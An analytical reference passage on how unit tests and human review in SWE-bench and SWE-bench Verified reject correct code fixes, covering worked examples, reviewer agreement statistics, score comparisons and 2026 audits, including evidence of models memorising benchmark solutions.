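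Xu and colleagues also think formats explain why false rejections affected more problems as training went on. The share of problems with at least one false rejection rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another, which they attribute to the models using more varied formats. But this count is cumulative, and a problem stays in it after a single false rejection. The share would therefore have risen even if the models had never changed how they wrote their answers.

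A direct test would compare the grader's recall on a weak and a strong model's answers to the problems both solved. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be the questions; otherwise, it would be the way the stronger model writes. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Whether the pattern holds for the frontier models of 2026 is also uncertain, because the strongest model they tested was a small open one from early 2025.

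Correct answers are also harder to establish for harder questions. *Theoria* (2026) includes a comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. Of 105 answers certified as correct, 96 strictly matched the answer key, and all 105 were defensible under a lenient standard that the paper's authors set. If the other nine are all correct, strict matching rejected 8.6% of the certified answers. But a defensible answer isn't necessarily correct, since two conflicting answers to an ambiguous question can both be defensible. The authors also have an interest in the certified answers being right. Until independent experts have judged the nine without knowing their source, 8.6% is best treated as an upper limit for this group of answers.

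## How unit tests reject working code

In SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it, the tests come from the programmers who originally fixed each problem. A different fix can solve the same problem and still fail those tests.

### How a SWE-bench task is made

Open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keep public lists of issues, which are mostly bug reports and feature requests. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers review it, may ask for changes, and merge it into the project when they are satisfied.

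In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after its fix, and dropped the pull request if the code didn't install or run properly or if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, from which OpenAI later selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

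Each task divides the pull request into two parts. The changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the reference patch. The model receives the issue text and the project's code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, the reference patch or the maintainers' review discussion.

The hidden tests belong to two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, and are meant to show that a response resolves the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that the response hasn't broken anything else. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A response gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that doesn't run counts as a failure.

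### Why a test of one fix is a poor general standard

The user writes the issue first, and the programmers write the fix and its tests later. In between, the programmers choose names and wording, and sometimes decide on a different change from the one the user had in mind. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding models, points out that whoever writes such a test already has the fix. The test often requires more than the issue specifies.

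Overly strict tests cause the original programmers little trouble. If a test checks an error message word for word and someone later improves the message, the test fails, and that person updates the test in the same pull request. A model evaluated on SWE-bench can't do this, because the benchmark hides the test and treats it as final.

The benchmark's validation can't detect this strictness because the only fix it tries is the reference patch. Liu and colleagues had a language model write other patches for 17,861 training tasks of this kind and run the tests on them. The model judged that the tests would reject a correct fix in 17.6% of the tasks and accept a wrong one in another 30.0%.

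### Four reasonable fixes that fail

The first case comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one of its text-processing tools accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, because the code always uses `copy=False`. The user ended the report by asking whether they had missed something. A reasonable fix would pass the user's choice on to the code that needs it. The programmers decided to retire the setting instead, and the hidden test contains this line:

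`with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=msg):`

The line requires the code to issue a deprecation warning, which tells users that a feature is due to be removed. The required message, stored in `msg`, begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". A fix that makes the setting work produces no warning, so it fails. A fix that deprecates the setting but words the warning differently also fails. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the task nearly impossible and notes that the programmers arrived at the wording only after discussion in the pull request, which the model can't read.

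A test that requires an exact error message can reject a correct fix even when the request is clear. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, in which the user asked for an error naming any missing required columns. The test accepts only one particular sentence, so it fails a fix that names the missing columns but words the message differently. A fairer test would check for the column names, since those are what the user asked for.

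The second case is the Pylint task from the start of this reference, in which a user wanted class diagrams to show type hints. A programmer can add them without writing a function called `get_annotation`, but the test file begins with this import:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The import specifies a location as well as a name, so a model that happened to write a function called `get_annotation` but put it in another file would still fail. Because the import error stops the whole test file, the model also fails every other required test in it.

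Jimenez and colleagues foresaw this fault. They ran each task's tests on the old code and removed the task if the log contained an import error or an attribute error, the errors Python usually raises when a name is missing. They explained that names are arbitrary and that even a human developer might find such a task impossible. This filter should have removed the Pylint task, because its import fails on the old code in this way, but the task ended up in SWE-bench Verified.

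The filter also misses some names by design. In another task, from Django, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which OpenAI says the issue doesn't explicitly require. Python normally reports an unknown parameter as a type error, and the filter doesn't look for those.

The third case is from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds a number x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. In the user's example, a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, so 0⁵ and a both leave a remainder of 0.

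A reasonable fix checks whether p divides a and, if so, returns 0. When p is a prime number such as 17, 0 is the only root in this case, so the fix is complete. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and the task describes only this one. The pull request also made the function work for composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. If p is 4 and n is 2, for instance, both 0 and 2 are roots of 0, but the simple check returns only 0. The simple fix therefore fails any hidden test that calls the function with a composite number. OpenAI reports that models often implement the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

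Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch in a task from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The pull request behind the task also closed three issues, but the model is given only one of them.

The fourth case comes from WALinuxAgent, a program that runs on Linux machines in Microsoft's cloud. Liu and colleagues found it in SWE-rebench, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. A user reported that the program's help text leaves out the option `-show-configuration`. The function that displays the help text is called `usage()`, and a reasonable fix adds the missing option to the text it prints. The only test of the fix begins with this line and then searches `message` for the name of the option:

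`message = usage()`

The original programmer had changed `usage()` to return the help text. With the simpler fix, the function prints the text and returns nothing, so the test has nothing to search. The language model that checked this task wrote the simpler fix, confirmed that the option now appeared in the help text, and received a score of zero. Liu and colleagues take this account from the model's own record and didn't confirm it with a separate run, but the test as they describe it would reject the simpler fix.

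A Django issue in SWE-benchVerified asks for a fix that restores the maximum username length to a login form's HTML. The test requires the program to store this limit as the number 255, so it rejects a fix that stores the text '255', even though both produce the same HTML. Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the HTML instead and re-graded 23 patches that had failed, of which 22 passed.

### Which faults a better description can cure

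OpenAI calls a test narrow if it requires a particular implementation, and wide if it checks functionality missing from the description. The Pylint and WALinuxAgent tests are narrow, and the SymPy tests are wide. The scikit-learn test is both, because it requires exact wording for a change the user didn't request.

In an underspecified task, the description doesn't make clear what the user wants. Wang and colleagues give the example of another SymPy issue, about badly formatted output. A maintainer had to ask the reporter for more information, and the reporter replied with code containing key details that the model never receives. The scikit-learn issue is also underspecified, because the user wasn't sure whether the behaviour was a bug.

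Some failures come from the environment in which the tests run, rather than from the task description or what the tests demand. When Liu and colleagues prepared 21,099 training tasks, they set aside 583 that they couldn't run reliably, including 69 in which the reference patch failed its own tests. They recorded these as measurement failures because their own set-up could have been the cause.

| Fault | Example | Rewriting the description | Rewriting the tests |
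|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test, unstated name | Pylint diagrams | Works: give the function's name and location | Works: check the diagrams |
| Narrow test, unstated design | WALinuxAgent help text | Works only by dictating the design | Works: check the printed text |
| Wide test | SymPy roots | Works: describe all three issues | Works: remove the tests for the other two |
| Underspecified task | SymPy formatting | Works: add the missing details | Helps only if the tests accept every sensible reading |
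| Test that contradicts the issue | Pylint data folder | Works only by changing the request | Works: accept what the issue asks for |
| Environment failure | Wrong version of Python | No effect | No effect: repair the environment |

To choose between the two repairs, Liu and colleagues added the missing requirement to the description if it concerned behaviour that users would notice. One such task comes from Cookiecutter, a program that creates new projects from templates. The issue is about Cookiecutter deleting a user's existing files when a script called a hook fails. Two of the three main tests also require it to keep the files after a different failure, an undefined variable in the template, so a fix for hooks alone passes only one test and gets no credit. Liu and colleagues rewrote the issue to cover any failure after Cookiecutter has started on the project folder.

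They discarded tasks whose tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the WALinuxAgent case. They argue that adding that requirement to the task description would turn a request to fix a bug into a request to reproduce someone's code.

This rule suits training data, where there are plenty of other tasks, but it is stricter than a benchmark needs. Programmers routinely agree on a function's name before one of them writes it. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, gives models a list of requirements and a description of the interface. These include many such names, but the tests still check some details that neither includes. If the Pylint task gave the name and location of `get_annotation`, the model would still have to work out how to read type hints and put them in the diagrams.

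In the scikit-learn task, by contrast, a complete description would have to include the instruction to retire the setting and the text of the warning. The model would then have little to do except copy that text. A better description can always prevent a false rejection, because a response that ignores a stated requirement is wrong, but it may also make the task easier or change what it measures.

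Adding information can't fix a test that contradicts the issue. Aggarwal and Hu describe another Pylint task, in which a user asks that the program follow a common standard and stop storing data in a folder directly under the home directory. The issue names `~/.local/share/` as the place for such data, but the test requires the user's cache folder instead. The 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all failed this task. Their patches all passed a looser version of the test, including one that used exactly the folder the issue names. Keeping the original test would require changing the task to something other than what the user wanted.

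### Problems with several correct outputs

Some programming problems explicitly allow more than one answer. Suppose a problem gives a map of towns and roads and asks for any shortest path from town 1 to town 4. The roads connect 1 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 4, and 3 with 4. The shortest paths are 1 2 4 and 1 3 4, which both use two roads.

If the stored output is 1 2 4, a grader that compares the text will reject 1 3 4. The outputs can differ because of an unimportant choice, such as the order in which a program tries the towns. A program that tries lower-numbered towns first finds the path through town 2, and one that tries higher-numbered towns first finds the path through town 3. Both programs use a correct method and do the same amount of work.

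Storing every correct output works for this map but not for large ones. Joining ten such maps in a row, so that the last town of each is the first town of the next, gives two choices per map and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, shortest paths. Joining twenty gives more than a million.

Programming contests solve this with a checker, a small program that tests whether an output has the property the problem asks for. For the shortest-path problem, the checker reads the map and the path, and asks three questions:

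1. Does the path start at town 1 and end at town 4?
2. Does a road connect each town on the path to the next?
3. Does the path use as few roads as possible, in this case two?

The checker accepts both 1 2 4 and 1 3 4. It rejects 1 4 because no road joins those towns, and 1 2 1 3 4 because that path uses four roads. To answer the third question, the checker can calculate the shortest length itself or count the roads in the stored output, regardless of which towns that path passes through.

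The effect of a missing checker depends on how often a problem's tests contain ties and how programs break them. Suppose a problem has ten tests, each with two shortest paths. A program that chose between them at random would match all ten stored outputs once in 1,024 attempts on average. Real programs usually follow a fixed rule, such as trying lower numbers first. A program that uses the same rule as the reference solution will probably pass every test, while one that uses the opposite rule will probably fail several. Because a single failure loses the credit, the score for this problem would depend mostly on an arbitrary choice of tie-breaking rule.

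The problem setter could also keep the stored output and change the question, for example by asking for the shortest path that comes first in numerical order. Exact comparison would then be fair, but the problem would be slightly harder because the program would also have to break ties correctly.

The same idea can make SWE-bench tests less strict. Aggarwal and Hu told a language model to rewrite tests that accept only one valid value so that they accept all valid values, and tests that require a fixed order so that they ignore order. The new username-length test is in effect a small checker, because it tests for the property the user asked for, a limit of 255 in the HTML.

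A checker can also be too loose. If the shortest-path checker left out the second question, it would accept 1 9 4 even if town 9 didn't exist. Aggarwal and Hu found a similar weakness in their looser test for the Pylint data folder. It accepts almost any full path containing the program's name, including `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary location that the issue doesn't support, so some of the 30 patches that passed this test may be wrong.

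### When a strict test is fair

Engineers rarely get complete instructions, so they read the surrounding code, follow its conventions and handle obvious related cases. A benchmark of engineering skill should arguably test whether models can do the same. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) defend the benchmark partly on these grounds. They note that maintainers vetted every merged fix. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, and write that the figure could be closer to 5% if reviewers relied more on each project's conventions.

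This argument is right about some tests. Brand and Denain deliberately judged tasks very strictly to get an upper estimate of how many were flawed. They counted one task as flawed because the issue mentioned only a failure with negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. But a programmer who learns that negative hours fail should think to check negative minutes too, so the test seems fair.

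Aggarwal and Hu draw the line in a more useful place. They imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the issue but haven't seen the tests or the original fix, and ask whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass. They rate the tests on a scale of four:

| Score | What the tests check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the issue describes | Fair |
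| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error or the same function on related inputs | Fair |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or a particular order | Too strict |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the fix, such as a new name that the issue never mentions | Too strict |

The test for negative minutes would probably score 2. The Astropy error message fits the definition of 3, and `get_annotation` fits the definition of 4.

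A score of 3 doesn't always mean that a test does much harm. Aggarwal and Hu give this score even if they expect most developers to make the same choice as the test. In four tasks that people had rated as fair, both of their language-model judges flagged an unstated detail, such as the order of a list after duplicates are removed. Nearly all the leading systems passed these tasks anyway. The judges also didn't have the rest of the project's code, so they may have missed conventions that specified that detail.

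Models may have seen the original fix in training, so a high pass rate doesn't prove that they inferred the convention. When GPT-5.2 solved the Django task that requires `edit_only`, its reasoning included a remark that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The code in the task predates that change, so OpenAI treats the remark as a sign that the model had learned about the later release in training.

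The maintainers' approval shows that the reference patch was acceptable, but not that they would have rejected a different one. A human contributor who chooses the wrong wording or function name usually hears about it during review and can change it. A model on SWE-bench gets no such comments, so to pass the test it has to guess what a reviewer would have asked for.

Wang and colleagues propose a more objective criterion, which treats an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had to ask for missing information. If an expert on the project understood the request, a model should have a fair chance of doing so too. This criterion works for the request, but not for every detail of the tests. A maintainer could understand the Astropy issue perfectly and still write a different error message, which is why they count unstated wording as a separate fault.

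Some tests reject a model's code because it follows convention, so convention can't justify those rejections. In the Django task about enormous years, the rejected fix treats them like any other invalid date. In the task about usernames, the rejected fix stores the limit as text, as Django's own text field does. A third Django issue asks for stored data to appear as valid JSON, a common data format, and suggests using an existing method. A patch that uses this method fails because the test includes a value that can't be stored as JSON. When Aggarwal and Hu removed that value from the test, all 20 of the failed patches they re-graded passed.

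## The human review that produced SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified after human reviewers screened the original SWE-bench for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. One risk category covered models that can act autonomously, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key part of that category's Medium level.

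The best systems of the time solved 20% of SWE-bench, but OpenAI's own testing had found tasks that seemed hard or even impossible to solve. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark systematically understated what models could do, and it blamed overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions, and environments that made tests fail regardless of the solution. The reviewers dealt with the tests and descriptions. For the environments, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators on new evaluation software that runs each task in a container, a packaged copy of the system the task needs.

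### How reviewers rated each task

The reviewers, 93 software developers with Python experience, covered a random sample of 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. The reviewers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study each one.

Three people rated each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of review, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

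OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked reviewers to imagine an engineer who has the project's code and the issue text but can't ask questions. Reviewers were not to open external links or read the discussion below the issue, because a model wouldn't see either. After rating the description, they read the reference patch and the new tests, and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass. The instructions told them to look for tests that rely on a function name, variable name or error message that appears only in the reference patch.

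| Level | Issue description | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution requires | "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions." | Keep |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists | They "cover the majority of correct solutions, however some unusual solutions may be missed" | Keep |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | "The tests work but some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed by the tests." | Remove |
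| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | They are "too narrow/broad" or "look for something different than what the issue is about" | Remove |

The scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting served as an example of a level 2 description and of level 3 tests.

Reviewers had to explain both ratings in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix and reported any other major problem. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings as final, so one reviewer could remove a task that the other two considered fair. It accepted losing some good tasks in order to be more confident in the rest. Oliva and colleagues write that a moderator resolved disagreements, but OpenAI's account describes only the most-severe-rating rule.

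The decision to keep or remove a task often depended on whether a solution that the tests would reject was "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable". Reviewers had to imagine that solution, since the instructions didn't ask them to write one or run the tests on it. A level 2 rating is therefore an engineer's prediction that the tests would reject a correct solution.

Such predictions can be wrong in either direction. A reviewer might worry about a fix that hardly anyone would write, or might find the choices in the reference patch so natural after reading it that no alternative comes to mind. Aggarwal and Hu checked their language-model judges for a similar effect. Showing the judges the reference patch changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while rerunning them changed 6. People may be easier to influence than these judges.

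### What the 61.1% measures

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems, which left about 539. It then selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

At least 31.1% of the tasks had both flags, because the two percentages add up to 99.4% and every flagged task was among the 68.3% that OpenAI removed. So at least four fifths of the tasks with a flagged description also had flagged tests, though the two flags could have come from different reviewers.

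The 61.1% is the share of tasks on which at least one of three reviewers saw a serious risk that the tests would reject a correct fix. It is not the share of correct fixes that SWE-bench rejected, which can't be worked out from the review. A level 2 test might reject 10% of correct fixes or 90%. If every task received the same number of correct fixes and only the flagged tests rejected any, the overall rejection rate would be 6% in the first case and 55% in the second.

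The figure also depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer flags any task's tests with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of the three flags them is (1 − p)³. Nobody flagged the tests for 38.9% of tasks, which gives p = 27%. OpenAI would then have reported 27% with one reviewer per task and 79% with five, for the same tests.

### How often the reviewers agreed

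Real reviewers aren't independent in this way, because all three will object to a plainly unfair test. OpenAI released the individual ratings, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automating such reviews, reused the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. Its counts imply that all three flagged the tests of 321 tasks, none flagged the tests of about 660, and the reviewers split on the remaining 718.

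If all 718 had one flag, the average reviewer would have flagged 33% of the tasks, and if all had two, 47%. Oliva and colleagues' analysis of the same ratings can narrow this range. They measured agreement on the tests with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and found a value of 0.41.

Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the share of pairs of ratings of the same task that disagree, and E is the share that would disagree by chance. Ratings split two to one on 718 of the 1,699 tasks, and two of the three pairs disagree in each split, so D is 718/1,699 × 2/3, or 0.28. With an alpha of 0.41, E must be about 0.48. E is also very nearly 2p(1 − p), where p is the flag rate, so p is about 39%.

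| Reviewers who flagged the tests | Tasks, if reviewers were independent | Tasks, from the actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 661 (39%) | about 660 (39%) |
| One | 733 (43%) | about 390 (23%) |
| Two | 271 (16%) | about 330 (19%) |
| Three | 33 (2%) | 321 (19%) |

The middle two figures in the last column could be off by about 50 because Oliva and colleagues rounded alpha to two decimals. Even so, the reviewers agreed far more than they would have if their ratings were independent, with ten times as many unanimous flags. Under a majority rule, OpenAI would have reported unfair tests in about 38% of the tasks instead of 61.1%.

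An alpha of 0.41 is still below the threshold of about two thirds that Oliva and colleagues use for reliable ratings. Reviewers agreed even less about the descriptions, for which the paper reports an alpha of 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. Only 61 descriptions were flagged by all three reviewers.

Oliva and colleagues also tried the procedure themselves. Seven software engineering researchers spent seven weeks rating 840 tasks from another collection, with two people rating each task. Their weekly agreement about the tests never rose above 0.39 and once fell slightly below chance. It was highest in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project whose subject they didn't know well. They concluded that what counts as an adequate test is inherently subjective.

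That conclusion fits the 718 split tasks better than the 321 unanimous ones. Aggarwal and Hu selected 112 tasks that OpenAI had excluded because all three reviewers flagged the tests. The reviewers had rated the descriptions of these tasks clear and noted no other major problem. Aggarwal and Hu used some of the tasks to develop the instructions for their two language-model judges and kept 67 for the final evaluation. Both judges flagged 65 of the 67. Like the reviewers, the judges only read the tests, so they could have made the same mistakes, but their verdicts suggest that the unanimous flags weren't a matter of personal taste.

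Unanimous approval seems less dependable. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* discarded 148 (22%) of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted, mostly on the grounds that the tests required an exact error message missing from the description. This would mean that even using the most severe of the three ratings left many strict tests in the dataset.

The true share is probably lower. The 148 include tasks on which the two checkers couldn't agree, and the paper's own example is doubtful. In that Django task, the test expects a message ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard command-line parser generates that wording automatically, so many correct fixes would produce it without guessing.

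METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers whether they would accept patches written by AI. It showed them only patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and counted all the others as unacceptable, which assumes that the tests rejected no acceptable patches. METR justified this partly by the 2024 review, which it called imperfect but likely to have reduced false rejections. That is plausible, but the reviewers disagreed with each other and may have overlooked problems, so there is little reason to assume that no false rejections remained.

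### GPT-4o's score on the new benchmark

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Both results used Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds OpenAI tried. A scaffold is the software that lets a model search and edit a project's code, and the choice of scaffold can affect the score considerably. According to Brand and Denain, GPT-4o scored only 23% on SWE-bench Verified with another scaffold, SWE-agent.

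Because the model and the scaffold stayed the same, most of the increase must come from the choice of tasks. Chance may account for a small part of it, since OpenAI ran each scaffold once. The new evaluation software may also have raised the score if the 16% was measured with the old version.

GPT-4o's scores imply that some of the removed tasks were solvable. It scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the 31.7% of tasks that survived the review. The surviving tasks account for only 10.5 of the 16 points, so it must have earned the other 5.5 by solving about 8% of the removed tasks. Roughly a third of its successes on the original benchmark therefore came from tasks that at least one reviewer had considered unsuitable.

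But 8% is far below 33.2%. Unfair tests and vague descriptions could explain the gap, but so could the removed tasks simply being harder.

SWE-bench Verified is easier than the original benchmark in at least one respect: reviewers estimated that 9% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 22.2% of the original tasks. This difference would have raised GPT-4o's score most if the model couldn't solve any of the longer tasks. In that case, its 16% score on the original benchmark would mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks, and the same rate would give it 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Having fewer long tasks therefore explains at most 2.7 points of the 17.2-point increase.

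The balance among the shorter tasks could have changed too. In SWE-bench Verified, 196 tasks (39%) are estimated to take less than 15 minutes. If only a quarter of the original tasks were this short and GPT-4o solved nothing else, the new mix would have raised its score to 25%, still well below 33.2%. The mix could explain the whole increase only if fewer than 19% of the original tasks were this short, assuming GPT-4o did no better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

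### The comparison within difficulty bands

OpenAI examined this question by grouping tasks into four bands by estimated completion time (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours) and averaging the results of all the scaffolds in each band. If the new benchmark differed only in having a larger share of easy tasks, the success rate within each band would stay the same.

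Within the bands, the rates appeared to stay the same for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its creators had filtered to make it easier, but they rose for SWE-bench Verified. The increase was clearest in the two easiest bands, which also have the most tasks. A shift from long tasks to short ones can't raise the rates within a band, so the review must have changed something else about the tasks.

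The review might still have removed more of the harder tasks within each band. Suppose the band from 15 minutes to an hour has 100 tasks. A model solves 40% of the 50 tasks that take 20 minutes and 10% of the 50 that take 50 minutes, or 25% overall. If reviewers remove 10 of the shorter tasks and 40 of the longer ones, its success rate rises to 34%, even if every test is fair.

The sizes of the reference patches suggest that something like this happened. In the data from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, reference patches average 78 lines for tasks whose tests all three reviewers flagged and 14 lines for tasks whose tests all three accepted. For comparison, Brand and Denain report that patches in SWE-bench Verified average 5 changed lines in the easiest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band.

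Larger fixes also tend to be harder for models. Ganhotra (2024) split the results on SWE-bench Verified by whether the fix required changes to one file or several. One leading system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 58% of the single-file tasks but 25% of the multi-file tasks.

The difference in patch size isn't conclusive, however. A few very large patches could account for much of the gap between 78 and 14 lines. A larger patch also introduces more names, messages and design choices that its tests might require, so the same tasks could be both harder and less fairly tested.

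The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain describe a check in which METR had engineers fix four tasks from the under-15-minute band, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to show how often the estimates are wrong, and it isn't clear how well the engineers knew the projects. But if many tasks in the easiest band really take an hour, the review could easily have removed the harder ones.

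Vague descriptions further complicate the comparison. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI told reviewers to estimate the time as though someone had clarified what the solution had to do. A vague request with a simple fix could therefore belong to the easiest band, even though the model received only the vague version. Removing such tasks would raise the success rate in that band even if the tests were no fairer. Vague tasks are worth removing from a benchmark, but the resulting increase doesn't measure how many correct fixes the tests had rejected.

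The released ratings would allow a more precise comparison. Between 22.8% and 30% of the tasks had flagged tests but no flagged description. Comparing these with unflagged tasks of similar length and patch size would remove much of the effect of vague descriptions and harder fixes, but it could still only show that models fail more often on tasks with flagged tests. Finding out how often those tests reject correct code would require examining the failed patches, which the 2024 review did not do.

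## The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had engineers examine the tasks that one of its models kept failing. It concluded that many of the tests reject correct work and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, it audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

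### What the engineers found in 138 tasks

OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer reported. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages OpenAI published.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
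|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material fault | 56 | 40.6% |

OpenAI writes in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct submissions. In the body of the post, however, that figure covers faults in the tests, the problem description or both, and it includes seven tasks whose faults OpenAI doesn't explain. Narrow and wide tests alone account for 75 tasks, or 54.3%, which is a safer figure for false rejection. Like the 61.1% from the 2024 review, this share counts tasks and doesn't show how many correct fixes the tests rejected.

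Three engineers had accepted the tests in each of those 75 tasks in the 2024 review, before OpenAI's new reviewers called them unfair.

The new audit could also have overcounted flawed tasks. If each of six engineers wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, 47% of sound tasks would receive at least one objection. The second team should have caught most of these mistakes, but OpenAI doesn't report how many objections it overturned. OpenAI also doesn't report giving the engineers any tasks that o3 had solved, which would have shown how often they object to an ordinary task.

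### Why 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model failed them. Unfair tests cause failures, so the sample probably contained a higher share of unfair tests than the rest of the benchmark.

Suppose 100 of 500 tasks have unfair tests, and a model consistently solves 90% of the fair tasks but only 20% of the unfair ones. That leaves 40 fair tasks and 80 unfair ones that it doesn't consistently solve. Engineers who review those 120 tasks will find unfair tests in 67% of them, compared with 20% of the whole benchmark. Some audits deliberately inspect the most suspicious cases, so Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep results from different samples separate in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

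The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If the engineers were right about them, the true share is at least that high, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu avoided the selection problem by having two language models judge all 500 tasks. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems solved, but 5% of those that at least nine in ten of the systems solved. They also flagged 4% of tasks that the researchers had reason to consider fair, so many of the flags on easy tasks may be mistakes. The 362 tasks that OpenAI skipped therefore probably contain far fewer unfair tests than the 138 it audited.

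Both totals are higher than Brand and Denain's estimate for Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. The way tasks were selected for review can't explain the difference, since 82 flawed tasks are more than 10% of the benchmark even if all the others are sound. The reviewers probably differed in how much they expected a programmer to infer from a project's conventions. Epoch AI still mentions the estimate on its page for the benchmark, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

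### Passing an unfair test from memory

A model can pass an unfair test if it has prior information about what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, GPT-5.2 got credit for 38% of the faulty tasks.

One of the 31 was the Django task that requires `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django introduced the parameter, decided to add it, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

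OpenAI gives direct evidence of memorisation for only this one of the 31 tasks. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a model that supplies an unstated detail may have remembered it, guessed it or inferred it from the project's code. OpenAI's engineers may also have been wrong to call some of the tasks almost impossible. But memorisation is a likely explanation when a test demands an arbitrary name or message, because a model can't deduce `get_annotation` from the bug report but can memorise it from the published fix.

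OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised tasks. For each task in the benchmark, GPT-5 received the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the model being tested. A judging model rated how much GPT-5 had elicited, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't disclosed too much. OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, but doesn't say how many.

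The published Gemini example is convincing because the model, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the new rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Claude quoted four lines of Astropy's code and the comment above them word for word. OpenAI describes this as recalling the change, but the fix deleted those lines, so Claude could have learned them from an older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix. The question also described what the change was meant to stop.

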